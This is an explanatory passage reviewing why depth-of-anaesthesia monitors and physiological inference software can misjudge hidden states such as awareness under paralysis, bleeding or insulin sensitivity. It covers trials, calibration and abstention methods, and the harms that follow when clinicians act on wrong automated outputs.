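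They trained it only on the first and last states, as in a conventional validation. Lempel–Ziv complexity, a popular measure of how varied a signal is, separated those two states almost perfectly but classified every segment of awake paralysis as "unaware". Average complexity was 0.84 when the volunteers were awake and able to move, 0.62 when they were awake and paralysed, and 0.55 when they were sedated and paralysed. About three quarters of the total drop came with paralysis, before anyone had received a sedative. Fast activity between 26 and 45 Hz did almost as badly, classifying only 1% of the awake, paralysed segments correctly.

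The error remained even when the training data included awake paralysis, because many of the measures had overlapping values in the two paralysed states, much as bleeding and vasodilation can produce the same blood pressure.

The Conox monitor is an example of how this gap can persist. *Processed EEG for personalized dosing of anesthetics during general anesthesia* reports that the monitor's index, qCON, uses 15 undisclosed EEG parameters, and that its validation involved recalculating it on recordings from an earlier BIS study. Agreement with BIS could not have exposed a fault that both indices share. *Time delay of the qCON monitor and its performance during state transitions* describes a later test on patients who had not been given a paralysing drug, and states that the results cannot show how qCON would behave if a paralysed patient became aware. Yet the review *Use of Intra-Operative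 EEG Monitoring for Nociception Balance Quantification* (2026) describes researchers trying the Conox on paralysed intensive care patients, because staff cannot judge their sedation from behaviour.

### Patients who cannot signal that they are awake

A patient who wakes during surgery can usually move if they have not been given a muscle-blocking drug, and this movement alerts the anaesthetist to give more anaesthetic. A paralysed patient cannot give this warning, and the monitor is also most likely to be wrong during paralysis.

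Britain's 5th National Audit Project collected reports of accidental awareness during general anaesthesia. *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, a chapter by Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo in the project's 2014 report, found that patients had received a blocking drug in 107 of the 110 certain or probable cases (97%), although anaesthetists used these drugs in only 46% of general anaesthetics. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of operation that need paralysis, and part from frightened patients being more likely to report what happened. An earlier study of 11,785 patients, cited in the chapter, found a smaller gap. Awareness occurred in 0.18% of patients who had received a blocking drug and 0.10% of those who had not.

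The older warning signs of awareness are also unreliable. Pandit and colleagues cite a review of 271 cases in which only 20% of the patients had a fast heartbeat and 18% had high blood pressure. Awareness can be severely distressing. In reports to the audit that involved blocking drugs, 51% of the patients had been distressed at the time, as had 77% of those who had felt both paralysis and pain. Even one of Schuller's volunteers, an anaesthesia professional who had agreed to the experiment and knew what the drug would do, said afterwards, "I honestly felt that I was going to die".

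### Trials of BIS-guided anaesthesia

The best evidence for BIS comes from trials that compared it with ordinary practice. In the B-Aware trial, reported in *Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia*, Myles, Leslie and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 2,463 surgical patients at high risk of awareness to BIS-guided anaesthesia or routine care. All were due to receive a muscle-blocking drug as part of their anaesthesia. Interviewers who did not know which group the patients were in questioned them up to three times over the following month, and three experts judged each report of awareness.

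Two of the 1,225 patients in the BIS group had confirmed awareness, compared with 11 of the 1,238 in the routine care group (p = 0.022), a reduction of 82% (95% confidence interval 17% to 98%). Preventing one case for every 138 patients monitored is worthwhile, especially as the BIS group received slightly lower doses of some anaesthetic drugs. But the result is based on only 13 cases. When the researchers also counted possible awareness, the BIS group had 22 cases and the routine care group had 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

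Two patients in the BIS group had confirmed awareness. One remembered a metal instrument in the mouth while the index was between 79 and 82. The monitor had given a correct warning, but the patient still became aware, and most of the anaesthetists in the trial had left the alarm off. The other patient heard voices and the saw cutting through the breastbone while the index was between 55 and 59, inside the recommended range.

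BIS has done less well against a more demanding alternative, measuring the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the air patients exhale. This end-tidal concentration can be observed directly, but it shows how much drug the patient is getting, not whether the patient is conscious. The B-Unaware trial, reported in *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index* (2008), assigned 2,000 high-risk patients to a protocol based on either BIS or the gas concentration, and each group had two definite cases of awareness. Avidan and colleagues then ran a larger trial, BAG-RECALL. The Hospitalist's *Conscious Awareness Cannot Yet Be Detected in All Cases* reports that the trial had 6,041 patients and used an alarm that sounded whenever the BIS or the gas concentration left its target range. BIS was no better at preventing awareness, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Device no better than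 cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness*.

Cochrane's *Bispectral index (BIS) for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery* combined the trials available by March 2019:

| Comparison | Patients | Awareness with BIS | Awareness with the alternative | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS or clinical signs | 9,765 | 3 per 1,000 | 9 per 1,000 | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.60) |
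| BIS or exhaled gas | 26,572 | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 1.13 (0.56 to 2.26) |

The reviewers rated both results as low-certainty evidence. Awareness is rare, and only five of the 27 trials in the first comparison recorded any cases. The anaesthetists always knew which patients had the monitor, so some of the benefit could come from closer attention. BIS also shortened recovery slightly, as patients opened their eyes about two minutes sooner than those whose anaesthetists relied on clinical signs.

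These results are compatible with the volunteer experiments. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 would become aware under routine care, and in seven of them the index rises early enough for the anaesthetist to prevent it. The monitor would cut awareness by 70%, but the other three patients could be awake while it shows a low reading. So the trials support using BIS rather than relying on clinical signs alone, but they don't show that a low reading rules out awareness.

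The British audit's recommendations reserved depth monitors mainly for when anaesthetic gas cannot be measured. Pandit and colleagues advised anaesthetists who paralyse a patient to use a gas monitor together with a nerve stimulator, which shows how strong the block is. They said a depth monitor may be necessary when the anaesthetic is given into a vein, because there is no exhaled gas to measure. This is sensible, but a paralysed patient receiving an intravenous anaesthetic has no gas reading and also lacks the muscle activity that the depth monitor's index depends on. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* (2026) recommended monitoring more than heart rate and blood pressure, and noted that existing advisories call for a prevention strategy to be considered for patients at high risk of awareness.

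### How closely the volunteers resemble patients

The experiments involved very few people, and those in the BIS, Entropy and Conox tests had received no anaesthetic. A patient who becomes aware during an operation usually has some anaesthetic in the blood and may be in pain. The drug could push the index lower than it went in the volunteers, and pain could push it higher, but the experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

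Muscle activity also seems to matter less once a patient is properly anaesthetised. In *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, researchers reversed the block in patients under general anaesthesia. The muscle signal rose significantly, but BIS did not change. Kang, Scott and colleagues mention earlier evidence in *Changes of BIS and AEPex at the return of consciousness* that BIS can predict when completely paralysed patients regain consciousness. A rise in the index may therefore be a useful warning even when its absolute level is too low.

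Still, some patients end up in almost the same position as the volunteers. If somebody confuses two syringes, a patient can receive the blocking drug with no anaesthetic. The audit's category for such errors included 17 reports involving a blocking drug, and Pandit and colleagues found that patients who went through this tended to suffer the worst psychological effects.

*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* adds that the drug sugammadex can now quickly reverse even a deep rocuronium block, so anaesthetists often keep patients deeply paralysed until the end of surgery. If the fault were common in practice, this change might have increased cases of awareness. The essay reports no anecdotal sign of an increase, but says one might go unnoticed without a study designed to detect it. It proposes a trial of patients with and without BIS monitoring who remain deeply paralysed throughout.

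### Reading the EEG itself

The volunteers' raw EEG still looked like that of an awake person while their BIS fell, so calculating the index lost evidence of wakefulness that was in the signal. An anaesthetist who looked at the trace, or at a spectrogram of its power at each frequency over time, might have noticed the mismatch.

Halder and colleagues' results give this idea some support. Below 15 Hz, the EEG of their awake volunteers looked much the same whether they were paralysed or not. Alpha power (8 to 13 Hz) rose under propofol, and a classifier using only this measure correctly labelled 93% of the awake, paralysed segments. With six volunteers, however, the 95% confidence interval ran from 44% to 97%. The researchers also could not confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, because by then they had deflated the cuff that kept one hand working.

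Alpha power is unlikely to work as a universal replacement. Halder and colleagues cite a study in which 4% of patients under two common anaesthetic gases had no alpha activity, and they note that ketamine and xenon affect alpha power differently from propofol. The raw EEG trace has similar limits. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* points out that natural sleep can resemble anaesthesia on the trace, and that nitrous oxide hardly changes it despite having a significant anaesthetic effect. Reading the trace also takes training and attention during an operation, and *Comparative analysis of the effect of electromyogram to bispectral index* describes the task as time-consuming and intricate.

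The isolated forearm technique does not rely on the EEG, and anaesthetists can use it on patients as well as volunteers. But they have to restore blood flow to the arm after about 20 minutes, and a patient who does not squeeze may be conscious but too confused to follow the instruction. A simpler precaution is to check the muscle signal, which many monitors display separately from the index. If a blocking drug has reduced this signal, the anaesthetist should not take a low index alone as evidence that the patient is unconscious.

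## Why the stated uncertainty can be too small, and how to report it

A depth-of-anaesthesia monitor displays its index as a single number with no margin of error. A program that computes a posterior can also report a range, such as blood loss of 45 to 55 ml a minute with 95% probability. But that probability is conditional on the model, so if the model's equations or assumptions are wrong, the program can report a narrow range around a wrong value.

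### Noisy readings, unknown parameters and wrong equations

In the first worked example, each millilitre of blood lost lowered the pressure by C = 0.02 mmHg, so a fall of 1 mmHg a minute meant a loss of 50 ml a minute. Suppose sensor noise makes the rate of fall uncertain by 0.1 mmHg a minute either way. Dividing by 0.02 then gives an interval of 45 to 55 ml a minute. If C for this patient is really 0.01, the true loss is about 100 ml a minute, far outside the interval. Halving the noise would narrow the interval to 47.5–52.5 ml a minute, but it would still be centred on 50.

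Sensor noise is the scatter in the readings. Taking more readings reduces its effect, but a program can overestimate the reduction if it treats related errors as independent. Six hundred readings with independent errors shrink the margin of error about 24-fold. If each error persists for a minute, 600 readings taken over ten minutes shrink it only about threefold, because they are equivalent to about ten independent readings. A program that treated all 600 as independent would report an interval roughly eight times too narrow.

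Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in the equations, such as C. If C could be from 0.01 to 0.02, the same fall in pressure implies a loss of 50 to 100 ml a minute. More pressure readings would hardly narrow this range, but measuring the response to a known volume of fluid could.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the process that produced the data. This patient's pressure may be falling because the vessels have relaxed, not because of bleeding. The model has no term for vessel relaxation, so it attributes any steady fall in pressure to bleeding, whatever the value of C. If the patient is not bleeding, the true answer is zero, and an interval that allowed for both sensor noise and uncertainty about C would still exclude it.

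### How an approximation shrinks the interval

The calculation can also understate uncertainty, even when the equations are right. An exact posterior often takes too long to compute, so many programs use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior. The variational autoencoders described earlier use this method. The simplest family, called mean-field, treats the hidden variables as independent.

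Take two hidden variables, blood volume and how relaxed the vessels are. A given pressure fits a small volume with tight vessels or a larger volume with relaxed ones, so the two are correlated in the posterior. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and each variable has a variance of 1. When the posterior is bell-shaped, the mean-field approximation reports this variance for each:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, and the square root of 0.19 is 0.44. The 95% interval should extend 1.96 either side of the centre, but the program reports 0.85 either side, so its interval is 44% of the correct width. That interval would contain the true value only about 61% of the time.

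The stated uncertainty is too small because variational inference usually penalises an approximation heavily for giving probability to combinations the posterior makes very unlikely. The true posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge, but the approximation treats the two variables as independent, so it cannot follow the diagonal. A round distribution as wide as the ridge is long would put probability outside the ridge, so the best-scoring approximation is a small one that fits inside. The reported variance of 0.19 is what the variance of blood volume would be if we knew exactly how relaxed the vessels were.

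Monitoring makes this worse because a hidden state at one moment is closely related to the states just before and after it. In a long series where neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 and the readings carry little information, a mean-field interval is about 32% of the correct width. With a correlation of 0.99, it is about 10%. Blood volume barely changes in a second, so a program that updates every second would be closer to the 0.99 case, although informative readings would bring the interval closer to the correct width.

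Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, show that variational approximations can fail to carry uncertainty forward in time. The stated uncertainty may be smallest where the approximation is poorest. They also found systematic errors in the learned parameters, which a more elaborate approximation sometimes made larger. Developers can check for understated uncertainty by running a slower, more exact method on a few recordings and comparing the widths of the intervals. This check would not reveal a misspecified model, because both methods would use the same equations.

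### Best estimates and averages

Many programs reduce the posterior to one number. Suppose the evidence has narrowed the earlier choice to bleeding, with a cardiac output close to 3 litres a minute, or vasodilation, with an output close to 5, and the two are equally likely. A program that reports the best fit will pick one, perhaps because of a little noise. If it picks bleeding and calculates the margin of error only from values near that fit, it might report 2.8 to 3.2 litres a minute and leave out vasodilation, which has half of the probability.

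The average is 4 litres, which describes neither patient. Adding a standard deviation of about 1 litre widens the range to include both, but makes 4 look like the most likely output when it is one of the least likely. A doctor might reasonably respond with a little fluid and a little vasopressor, which could be the wrong treatment for either patient.

### Training on simulated patients

Developers of recent cardiovascular software try to estimate the whole posterior by simulation-based inference. They run a simulator of the circulation many times with different hidden values, then train a neural network to infer those values from the simulated signals. In *Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers* (2024), Manduchi, Wehenkel and colleagues used a simulator of blood flow in the 116 largest arteries. They created about 80,000 virtual people and kept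 the 32,246 whose blood pressures were plausible.

For each one, they produced eight seconds of arterial pressure at the wrist and eight seconds of the photoplethysmogram (PPG), the pulsing light signal an oximeter records at the finger. They added random noise and turned some signals upside down, as can happen in real recordings. The network received one type of signal and returned a joint posterior for heart rate, cardiac output, vascular resistance and the time the heart takes to eject blood.

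Training rewards the network for giving high probability to the true value, which the developers know because they chose it for the simulation. Intervals that are too narrow score badly because they miss many true values. This avoids the shrinkage of the mean-field example, at least for patients like the simulated ones. At almost all noise levels, the stated probabilities for new simulated patients matched how often the intervals contained the true value. A network trained on clean signals failed on noisy ones, so this result depended on simulating suitable noise.

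Manduchi and colleagues then tested the network on recordings from 49 surgical patients. For most patients, the cardiac output estimated from the pressure signal had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded output. When the researchers discarded the estimates with the widest posteriors, the average error of the rest fell, and a stricter cut-off reduced it further. The readings with the most uncertain heart rates were usually very noisy or had shapes the simulator could not reproduce well.

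This is useful for rejecting bad signals, but it does not show that the intervals are wide enough. Suppose a program reports a margin of 0.2 litres for clean signals and 0.4 for noisy ones, while the true errors are typically 1 and 2 litres. With equal numbers of each, discarding the noisy signals would cut the average error from 1.5 litres to 1, but every interval would still be about five times too narrow. The comparison of stated probability with actual coverage used simulated patients, for whom the simulator is correct by definition.

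The intervals are probably less reliable for real patients than for simulated ones. Manduchi and colleagues write that the network could track changes in patients' cardiac output but not its absolute value. They attribute such errors to misspecification, a mismatch between the simulator and real physiology, and note, for example, that the simulator describes the flow of blood out of the heart with only five numbers. Further training on a few real patients improved the estimates, but it required measured values for those patients.

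### Estimating cardiac output from a finger sensor

The earlier work used simple equations to relate arterial pressure to the PPG, which was one of the weakest parts of the simulation. In November 2025, Palumbo, Saengkyongam and colleagues replaced these equations with a variational autoencoder trained on 333,690 pairs of real pressure and PPG recordings from intensive care (*Hybrid Modeling of Photoplethysmography for Non-invasive Monitoring of Cardiovascular Parameters*).

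Given eight seconds of PPG, the program generates ten pressure waveforms that could plausibly have accompanied it. For each waveform, a network trained on the simulator draws 20 possible sets of hidden values. The program reports the average of the 200 draws as its estimate and their standard deviation as its uncertainty. The standard deviation therefore reflects uncertainty about which waveform is right and which hidden values produced each waveform, but not the possibility that the simulator is wrong.

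When the researchers replaced the autoencoder, which generated several waveforms, with a network that produced only one, the average correlation with recorded cardiac output fell from 0.53 to 0.40. They explain that one PPG can fit several pressure waveforms, so training a network to give one answer pushes it towards their average.

The test included 128 patients having non-cardiac surgery. The correlation of 0.53 for changes in cardiac output was higher than the 0.33 from a network trained directly on labelled patient data, but lower than the 0.73 that the same simulator-trained network achieved with real arterial pressure. Estimates of absolute cardiac output were poor, with an average error of 1.4 litres a minute. This is partly because the program treats each eight-second segment separately, without other information about the patient, so the same patient-specific error can recur in every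 segment and would remain after averaging many of them.

To test the uncertainty, Palumbo and colleagues looked at the 12 segments with the most uncertain heart rate and the 12 with the least, and found that the most uncertain were visibly noisy while the least uncertain were clean. But heart rate is the easiest of the four quantities to estimate from a pulse signal, and even a clean signal can contain little information about cardiac output. The researchers did not report how often the intervals for cardiac output contained the recorded value, which a doctor would need to know.

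### What extra sensors do to the interval

Adding a signal can resolve an ambiguity, but it may also make the uncertainty interval too narrow. In *Impact of Multiple Non-Invasive Biosignals on Cardiovascular Biomarker Estimation via Simulation-Based Inference*, Maeda, Nakano and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 sets of signals and combined the PPG and arterial pressure with a ballistocardiogram, which records the tiny movements of the body as the heart ejects blood.

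In one example, the PPG and pressure together gave a posterior with several peaks, and adding the ballistocardiogram left a single peak close to the truth. Across the test cases, the R² for the best estimate rose from 0.951 to 0.999 for cardiac output and from 0.799 to 0.991 for vascular resistance. The intervals for the main quantities were narrowest with all three signals.

Calibration did not improve in the same way. Maeda and colleagues measured the average gap between the stated probability and the share of intervals that contained the truth. For example, if 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, the gap is 10 percentage points. For mean arterial pressure, the average gap rose from 2.2 points with the ballistocardiogram alone to 8.6 points with all three signals. This measure does not show whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow, but the researchers warn that the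 posterior may become too concentrated as signals are added.

The stated uncertainty can be too small when signals share an error. If two signals with independent errors each give cardiac output with a standard deviation of 1 litre per minute, combining them reduces it to 0.71. If both are wrong for the same reason, such as poor blood flow to the arm, the second adds nothing and the standard deviation should stay at 1. Maeda and colleagues point out that the PPG and the arterial pressure wave are very similar signals. Their study used no patients, and the body shape in their ballistocardiogram model came from one person.

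Having too few sensors creates a different danger. Ito and Wasa (2026), in *Partial Observation Amplifies Model Mismatch in MAP Estimation via Information-Curvature Margins*, analysed how far a wrong model moves the best estimate of a system's starting state when sensors record only part of that state. In the simplest case:

shift in the estimate = push from the model error / curvature

Curvature is how quickly the fit gets worse as the estimate moves away from its best value. It is high for a quantity that the sensors pin down well and low for one that they barely detect. If the push is 2, the estimate moves by 0.02 when the curvature is 100 and by 2 when it is 1.

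Even if a program reports a wider interval for the poorly sensed quantity, that interval may still be too narrow. In this simple case, the standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the curvature, so it rises from 0.1 for the well-sensed quantity to 1 for the poorly sensed one. The interval is ten times wider, but the error is a hundred times larger. The error therefore grows from 0.2 to 2 standard deviations, which puts the estimate from the true model just outside the 95% interval.

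Ito and Wasa tested their theory on a simulated pendulum and a simulated chain of ten masses joined by springs. Placing sensors to strengthen the most poorly sensed direction made the shift 1.9 to 2.8 times smaller than placing them to collect the most total information. Total information can therefore be a poor guide to which sensor a patient needs. The theory assumes that all inputs are known, and the shift may be harder to limit when the input is a hidden driver.

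### Why calibration methods need true values

Conformal prediction is a popular way to obtain reliable intervals even when the model is poor. A developer might take 99 patients whose true values are known, compute the program's error for each, and sort the errors by size. The 95th smallest error becomes the margin for new patients. If that margin is 1.8 litres a minute, the program reports its estimate plus or minus 1.8. The interval will contain the true value at least 95% of the time on average, provided the new patients are drawn from the same population as the 99.

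The method needs those 99 true values, and for many hidden quantities nobody has them. In *Inferring Optical Tissue Properties from Photoplethysmography using Hybrid Amortized Inference*, Behrmann, Cervera and colleagues (2025) tried to infer properties of the skin and blood from light signals. Measuring those properties in a living person is invasive, so they had no labelled patient data and relied on simulated signals with known answers. Other calibration methods also need true values. For example, adjusting a program whose "80% bleeding" alerts are right only 60% of the time requires knowing which patients were bleeding.

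A developer can calibrate against a stand-in for the hidden driver, but the guarantee then applies to the stand-in. Intervals calibrated against thermodilution will contain the thermodilution reading 95% of the time, and intervals calibrated on simulated patients will contain the simulated value. Calibrating against blood pressure would produce good intervals for future blood pressure, but not for the bleeding or vasodilation that affects it.

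Even with good reference values, the intervals can be unreliable for some patients. Patients with an invasive catheter are usually sicker than those without one, so a margin learned from them may not suit others. The 95% is also an average across patients. Suppose nine in ten patients are stable and the remaining tenth might be bleeding. If the intervals are right for 98% of the stable patients but only 68% of the others, the overall figure is still 95%.

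### Reporting alternatives and assumptions

When a posterior has several peaks, the simplest improvement is to list the explanations in order of probability instead of averaging them. "Bleeding 55%, vasodilation 35%, weak heart 10%" shows a doctor what to check next, though how clinicians read such a display is a separate question. Each explanation needs its own estimates, since cardiac output and vascular resistance differ between bleeding and vasodilation.

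The percentages in such a list always add up to 100, even when every explanation fits badly. Suppose a program compares only bleeding and vasodilation, gives them equal starting probabilities, and then gets a reading that has a probability of 2% under bleeding and 1% under vasodilation. It will report bleeding at 67%. If the program also includes an "unknown cause" with the same starting probability and a much broader range of expected readings, which gives this reading a probability of 5%, it will report an unknown cause at 62.5%, bleeding at 25% and vasodilation at 12.5%.

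The premature-baby model's X-factor served as this unknown cause. If the developer makes it too broad or too likely to begin with, the model will use it to explain any patient who is slightly unusual. If it is too narrow, it will miss the patients it is meant to catch. Developers could tune it on recordings of conditions they deliberately left out of the named list.

A program should also show how much its answer depends on assumptions that cannot be determined from the data. In the bleeding example, it could repeat the calculation with C at 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, and report losses of 100, 67 and 50 ml a minute. If the team would call the surgeon at any of these rates, it doesn't need to determine C first. If the estimated bleeding falls to zero when the calculation allows the vessels to relax, the team needs to know that before acting on the alert. An ultrasound scan might then be more useful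 than a more precise calculation.

### Giving no estimate when the uncertainty is high

Abstention means that a model gives no estimate when the data do not support one. *Continuous noninvasive blood gas estimation in critically ill pediatric patients* (Dong, Xu-Wilson and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for children on ventilators that can abstain. Doctors adjust the ventilator using the acidity (pH) and carbon dioxide level of the child's blood, but frequent sampling is painful, and small children have little blood to spare. The program starts with the values from the last blood sample and updates them using exhaled carbon dioxide, oxygen saturation and changes in the ventilator settings.

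The researchers trained separate versions of the model on different parts of the data and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. They set the limit on uncertainty so that the program would abstain on about a quarter of samples. They then tested it on 4,030 later samples from 286 other children at the same Los Angeles hospital. The table shows the error that 95% of estimates stayed within.

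| Samples | Before abstention | After abstention |
|---|---|---|
| pH, all samples | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| pH, acidic blood (below 7.3) | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| Carbon dioxide, all samples | 9.7 mmHg | 8.7 mmHg |
| Carbon dioxide, high levels (60–120 mmHg) | 18.0 mmHg | 13.5 mmHg |

Leaving out the quarter of samples on which the models disagreed most reduced the overall error by only about a tenth, but it reduced the error by a quarter for children with high carbon dioxide, for whom mistakes matter more. Leaving out the same number of samples at random did not reduce the error in the development data, so the disagreement did identify less reliable estimates.

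Models that use the same formula and learned from the same hospital's records can agree on a wrong answer, because their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the parameters more than misspecification. When the program did not abstain for children with acidic blood, the range around its estimate reached the correct pH category 74% of the time. In the other 26%, it would have been better to give no estimate, or at least a wider range.

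Abstention works reasonably well here because staff can take a blood sample when the program gives no estimate. These samples also allowed Dong and colleagues to check where to set the limit. When a program gives no estimate of ongoing blood loss, however, the team is left with slower or less complete checks. Dong and colleagues could not tell in advance which children would produce many uncertain estimates, and they recommend a randomised trial to find out whether the program is safe and useful at the bedside.

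### STAR, an insulin protocol that doses against a range

STAR (Stochastic Targeted) uses uncertainty to limit insulin treatment. Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose. Insulin lowers it, but too much can lower it dangerously. The right dose depends on insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly the patient's body responds to insulin. No bedside sensor records this sensitivity, and it can change within hours.

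According to *Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control*, the STAR program estimates insulin sensitivity every hour by fitting a model of metabolism to recent glucose measurements. It then forecasts how the sensitivity might change over the next one to three hours, using data on how it changed in earlier patients. According to *Risk and reward*, the program uses the 5th to 95th percentile range of future sensitivity to calculate the range of glucose levels that would follow from each combination of insulin and nutrition. It then chooses a combination that keeps the risk of glucose falling below 4.4 mmol/L at 5%, or at another limit that the hospital sets.

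As a simplified example, suppose a patient's glucose is 8 mmol/L, the target is 6, and each unit of insulin will most likely lower it by 1. Based on the best estimate alone, the dose would be two units. If the 95th percentile of the forecast is a fall of 1.5 per unit, two units would bring glucose down to 5, which is acceptable. If the forecast is less certain, with a 95th percentile of 2.5 per unit, two units could bring it down to 3. The program would then allow no more than about 1.4 units, even though its best estimate of the sensitivity is the same.

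STAR is also easier to check than software that infers bleeding, because staff measure glucose again within a few hours. Developers can check whether glucose falls below the forecast range about as often as the program predicts, even though nobody observes the true insulin sensitivity. This check tests the part of the inference that determines the dose, but it would not protect a patient whose metabolism starts to change in ways that were rare in the earlier patients' data.

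The 5% limit applies to each dosing decision. If a patient had 12 decisions in a day, each with the full 5% risk and independent of the others, the chance of at least one reading below 4.4 would be 46%. But 4.4 is the bottom of the target range, well above the levels that cause severe harm, and many decisions will carry less than the maximum risk. In *Pilot trial of STAR in the medical ICU* (2012), Fisk, Le Compte and colleagues added limits that do not depend on the forecast. They capped injected insulin at 6 units an hour and limited the increase at each decision to 2 units.

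The evidence is more encouraging for glucose control than for patients' survival. Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2020), who include developers of the method, write in *Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* that risk-based dosing has significantly improved the safety and performance of glucose control. Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand adopted a version of STAR as its standard of care, and *Improved risk-based glycemic control for critically ill patients* (2020) describes an audit of the first 200 treatment episodes. The early pilots had only 7 and 13 patients.

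These numbers are too small to establish how often rare harms occur. Even if none of 200 patients had a dangerously low glucose level, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. It is also unclear how much patients generally benefit from tighter glucose control. *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control* cites studies in which insulin treatment reduced organ failure, and others that could not reproduce this benefit and found more low glucose levels. A well-calibrated forecast can help staff reach a glucose target more safely, but staff cannot use it to determine which target is best for the patient.

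## How clinicians and automatic devices turn a wrong inference into harm

STAR lowers the dose when its forecast is uncertain, which limits the damage a wrong estimate can do. Most monitoring software only displays a message, such as "ongoing blood loss", and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. Any harm depends on that decision, which staff may have to make when most of the alerts they see are false.

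### Why most bleeding alerts can be false

Suppose a program flags 90% of the patients who are bleeding (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If 2% of the patients on a ward are bleeding, that is 20 of every 1,000, and the program flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who aren't bleeding. Only 18 of the 116 alerts, or about 16%, are right.

If 20% of the patients were bleeding, the same program would be right in 69% of its alerts, so a developer who tests it on high-risk patients may get a much better figure than an ordinary ward will. A second test can help. If it were as accurate as the program and its errors were independent of the program's, 62% of the patients flagged by both would be bleeding. Rechecking the pressure trace that set off the alert would add much less, because the program has already used it.

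This calculation assumes the program makes one decision per patient. If it made a new decision every hour and its errors were independent, 92% of the patients who weren't bleeding would set off at least one false alert in a day. Real errors tend to persist in the same patients, so the share would be lower, but staff would still see many false alerts.

An alert that is right 16% of the time can be useful if clinicians respond by checking the drains or doing a quick ultrasound scan, but it is a poor reason to give a transfusion. The absence of an alert is more informative on average, since only two of the 884 unflagged patients are bleeding. But those two may well be patients for whom the program's assumptions fail, and repeating the calculation would not find them.

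### Four routes from a wrong inference to harm

The most obvious way a wrong inference causes harm is by leading to the wrong treatment. Suppose a patient's heart is failing after surgery. Blood pressure drops, the heart speeds up and the program reports blood loss, so the doctor gives a litre of fluid. The weak heart cannot pump the extra volume, so pressure builds up in the blood vessels of the lungs, fluid leaks into the air spaces and the patient's oxygen level falls.

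That sequence is based on physiology, not on a recorded case involving such software, but clinicians have given wrong treatment after other automated readings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of all the cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. A doctor can check such a label by looking at the trace, which is much easier than checking for hidden bleeding.

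False reassurance can harm patients by leading staff to delay or skip care. For example, a patient on beta-blockers may be bleeding slowly into the abdomen while the heart rate stays at 75 and the program gives bleeding a low probability. A nurse with sicker patients to see may then put off the next check from 15 minutes to an hour. Experiments have documented this kind of error in cancer screening. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found without the computer. In the B-Aware trial, the patient who heard the saw was aware while the monitor showed a reassuring number, although nobody knows whether the anaesthetist would have acted differently without it.

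Clinicians can also stop looking for other causes once they have a plausible explanation. For example, the program attributes low blood pressure to relaxed vessels, the doctor starts noradrenaline, and the pressure recovers, so nobody does the ultrasound scan that would have shown blood collecting around the heart. This argument rests mostly on reasoning about how diagnosis works, but an eye-tracking experiment in a simulated intensive care unit, described below, gives it some indirect support.

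In self-confirmation, the treatment changes the signals and the program counts the change as evidence that it was right. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60% to bleeding and 40% to vasodilation (relaxed blood vessels), the team gives 500 ml of fluid, and blood pressure rises. If fluid raises the pressure in 90% of patients with bleeding and 70% of those with vasodilation, the probability of bleeding should increase only to 66%. But if the developer assumed that just 10% of patients with vasodilation respond to fluid, the program will calculate 93%, and the team may order more fluid or blood.

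A program like iCVS could also mislead staff because its estimate of net fluid flow should turn positive during the infusion whether or not the patient was ever bleeding. Staff might then think they had controlled the bleeding. If a developer later labels everyone who received a transfusion as having bled, the next version of the program will be trained on the false alert as if it had been correct.

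These haemodynamic examples are again based on reasoning about mechanisms. Insulin pumps provide a documented case in which a false reading leads to treatment that causes a real disturbance.

### Why a named cause may persuade more than a risk score

A doctor who sees a score of "72 out of 100" knows that something may be wrong but still has to look for the cause. If the program instead reports "ongoing blood loss", it gives the doctor a cause and suggests a treatment. That explanation also seems to fit the low blood pressure and fast heart rate on the monitor, but the program chose bleeding because it fitted those same two signals, so they can't independently confirm it.

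Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether clinicians find a named hidden cause more persuasive than a general risk score. A fair test would randomly assign clinicians to see one or the other for the same patients, using equally accurate software. The closest experiments gave all clinicians scores for named diagnoses, or compared different ways of recommending a treatment. They show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but they don't isolate the effect of naming a cause.

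### A randomised study of deliberately biased AI

Jabbour and colleagues published the most relevant of these experiments in 2023. It concerned acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer meet the body's needs. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of them, and each needs a different treatment. As with low blood pressure, clinicians have to infer the cause from overlapping signs.

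The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read cases drawn from real patients, with the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of the three diagnoses was. According to The Hospitalist, the main outcome was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. The clinicians averaged 73.0% on two cases without AI.

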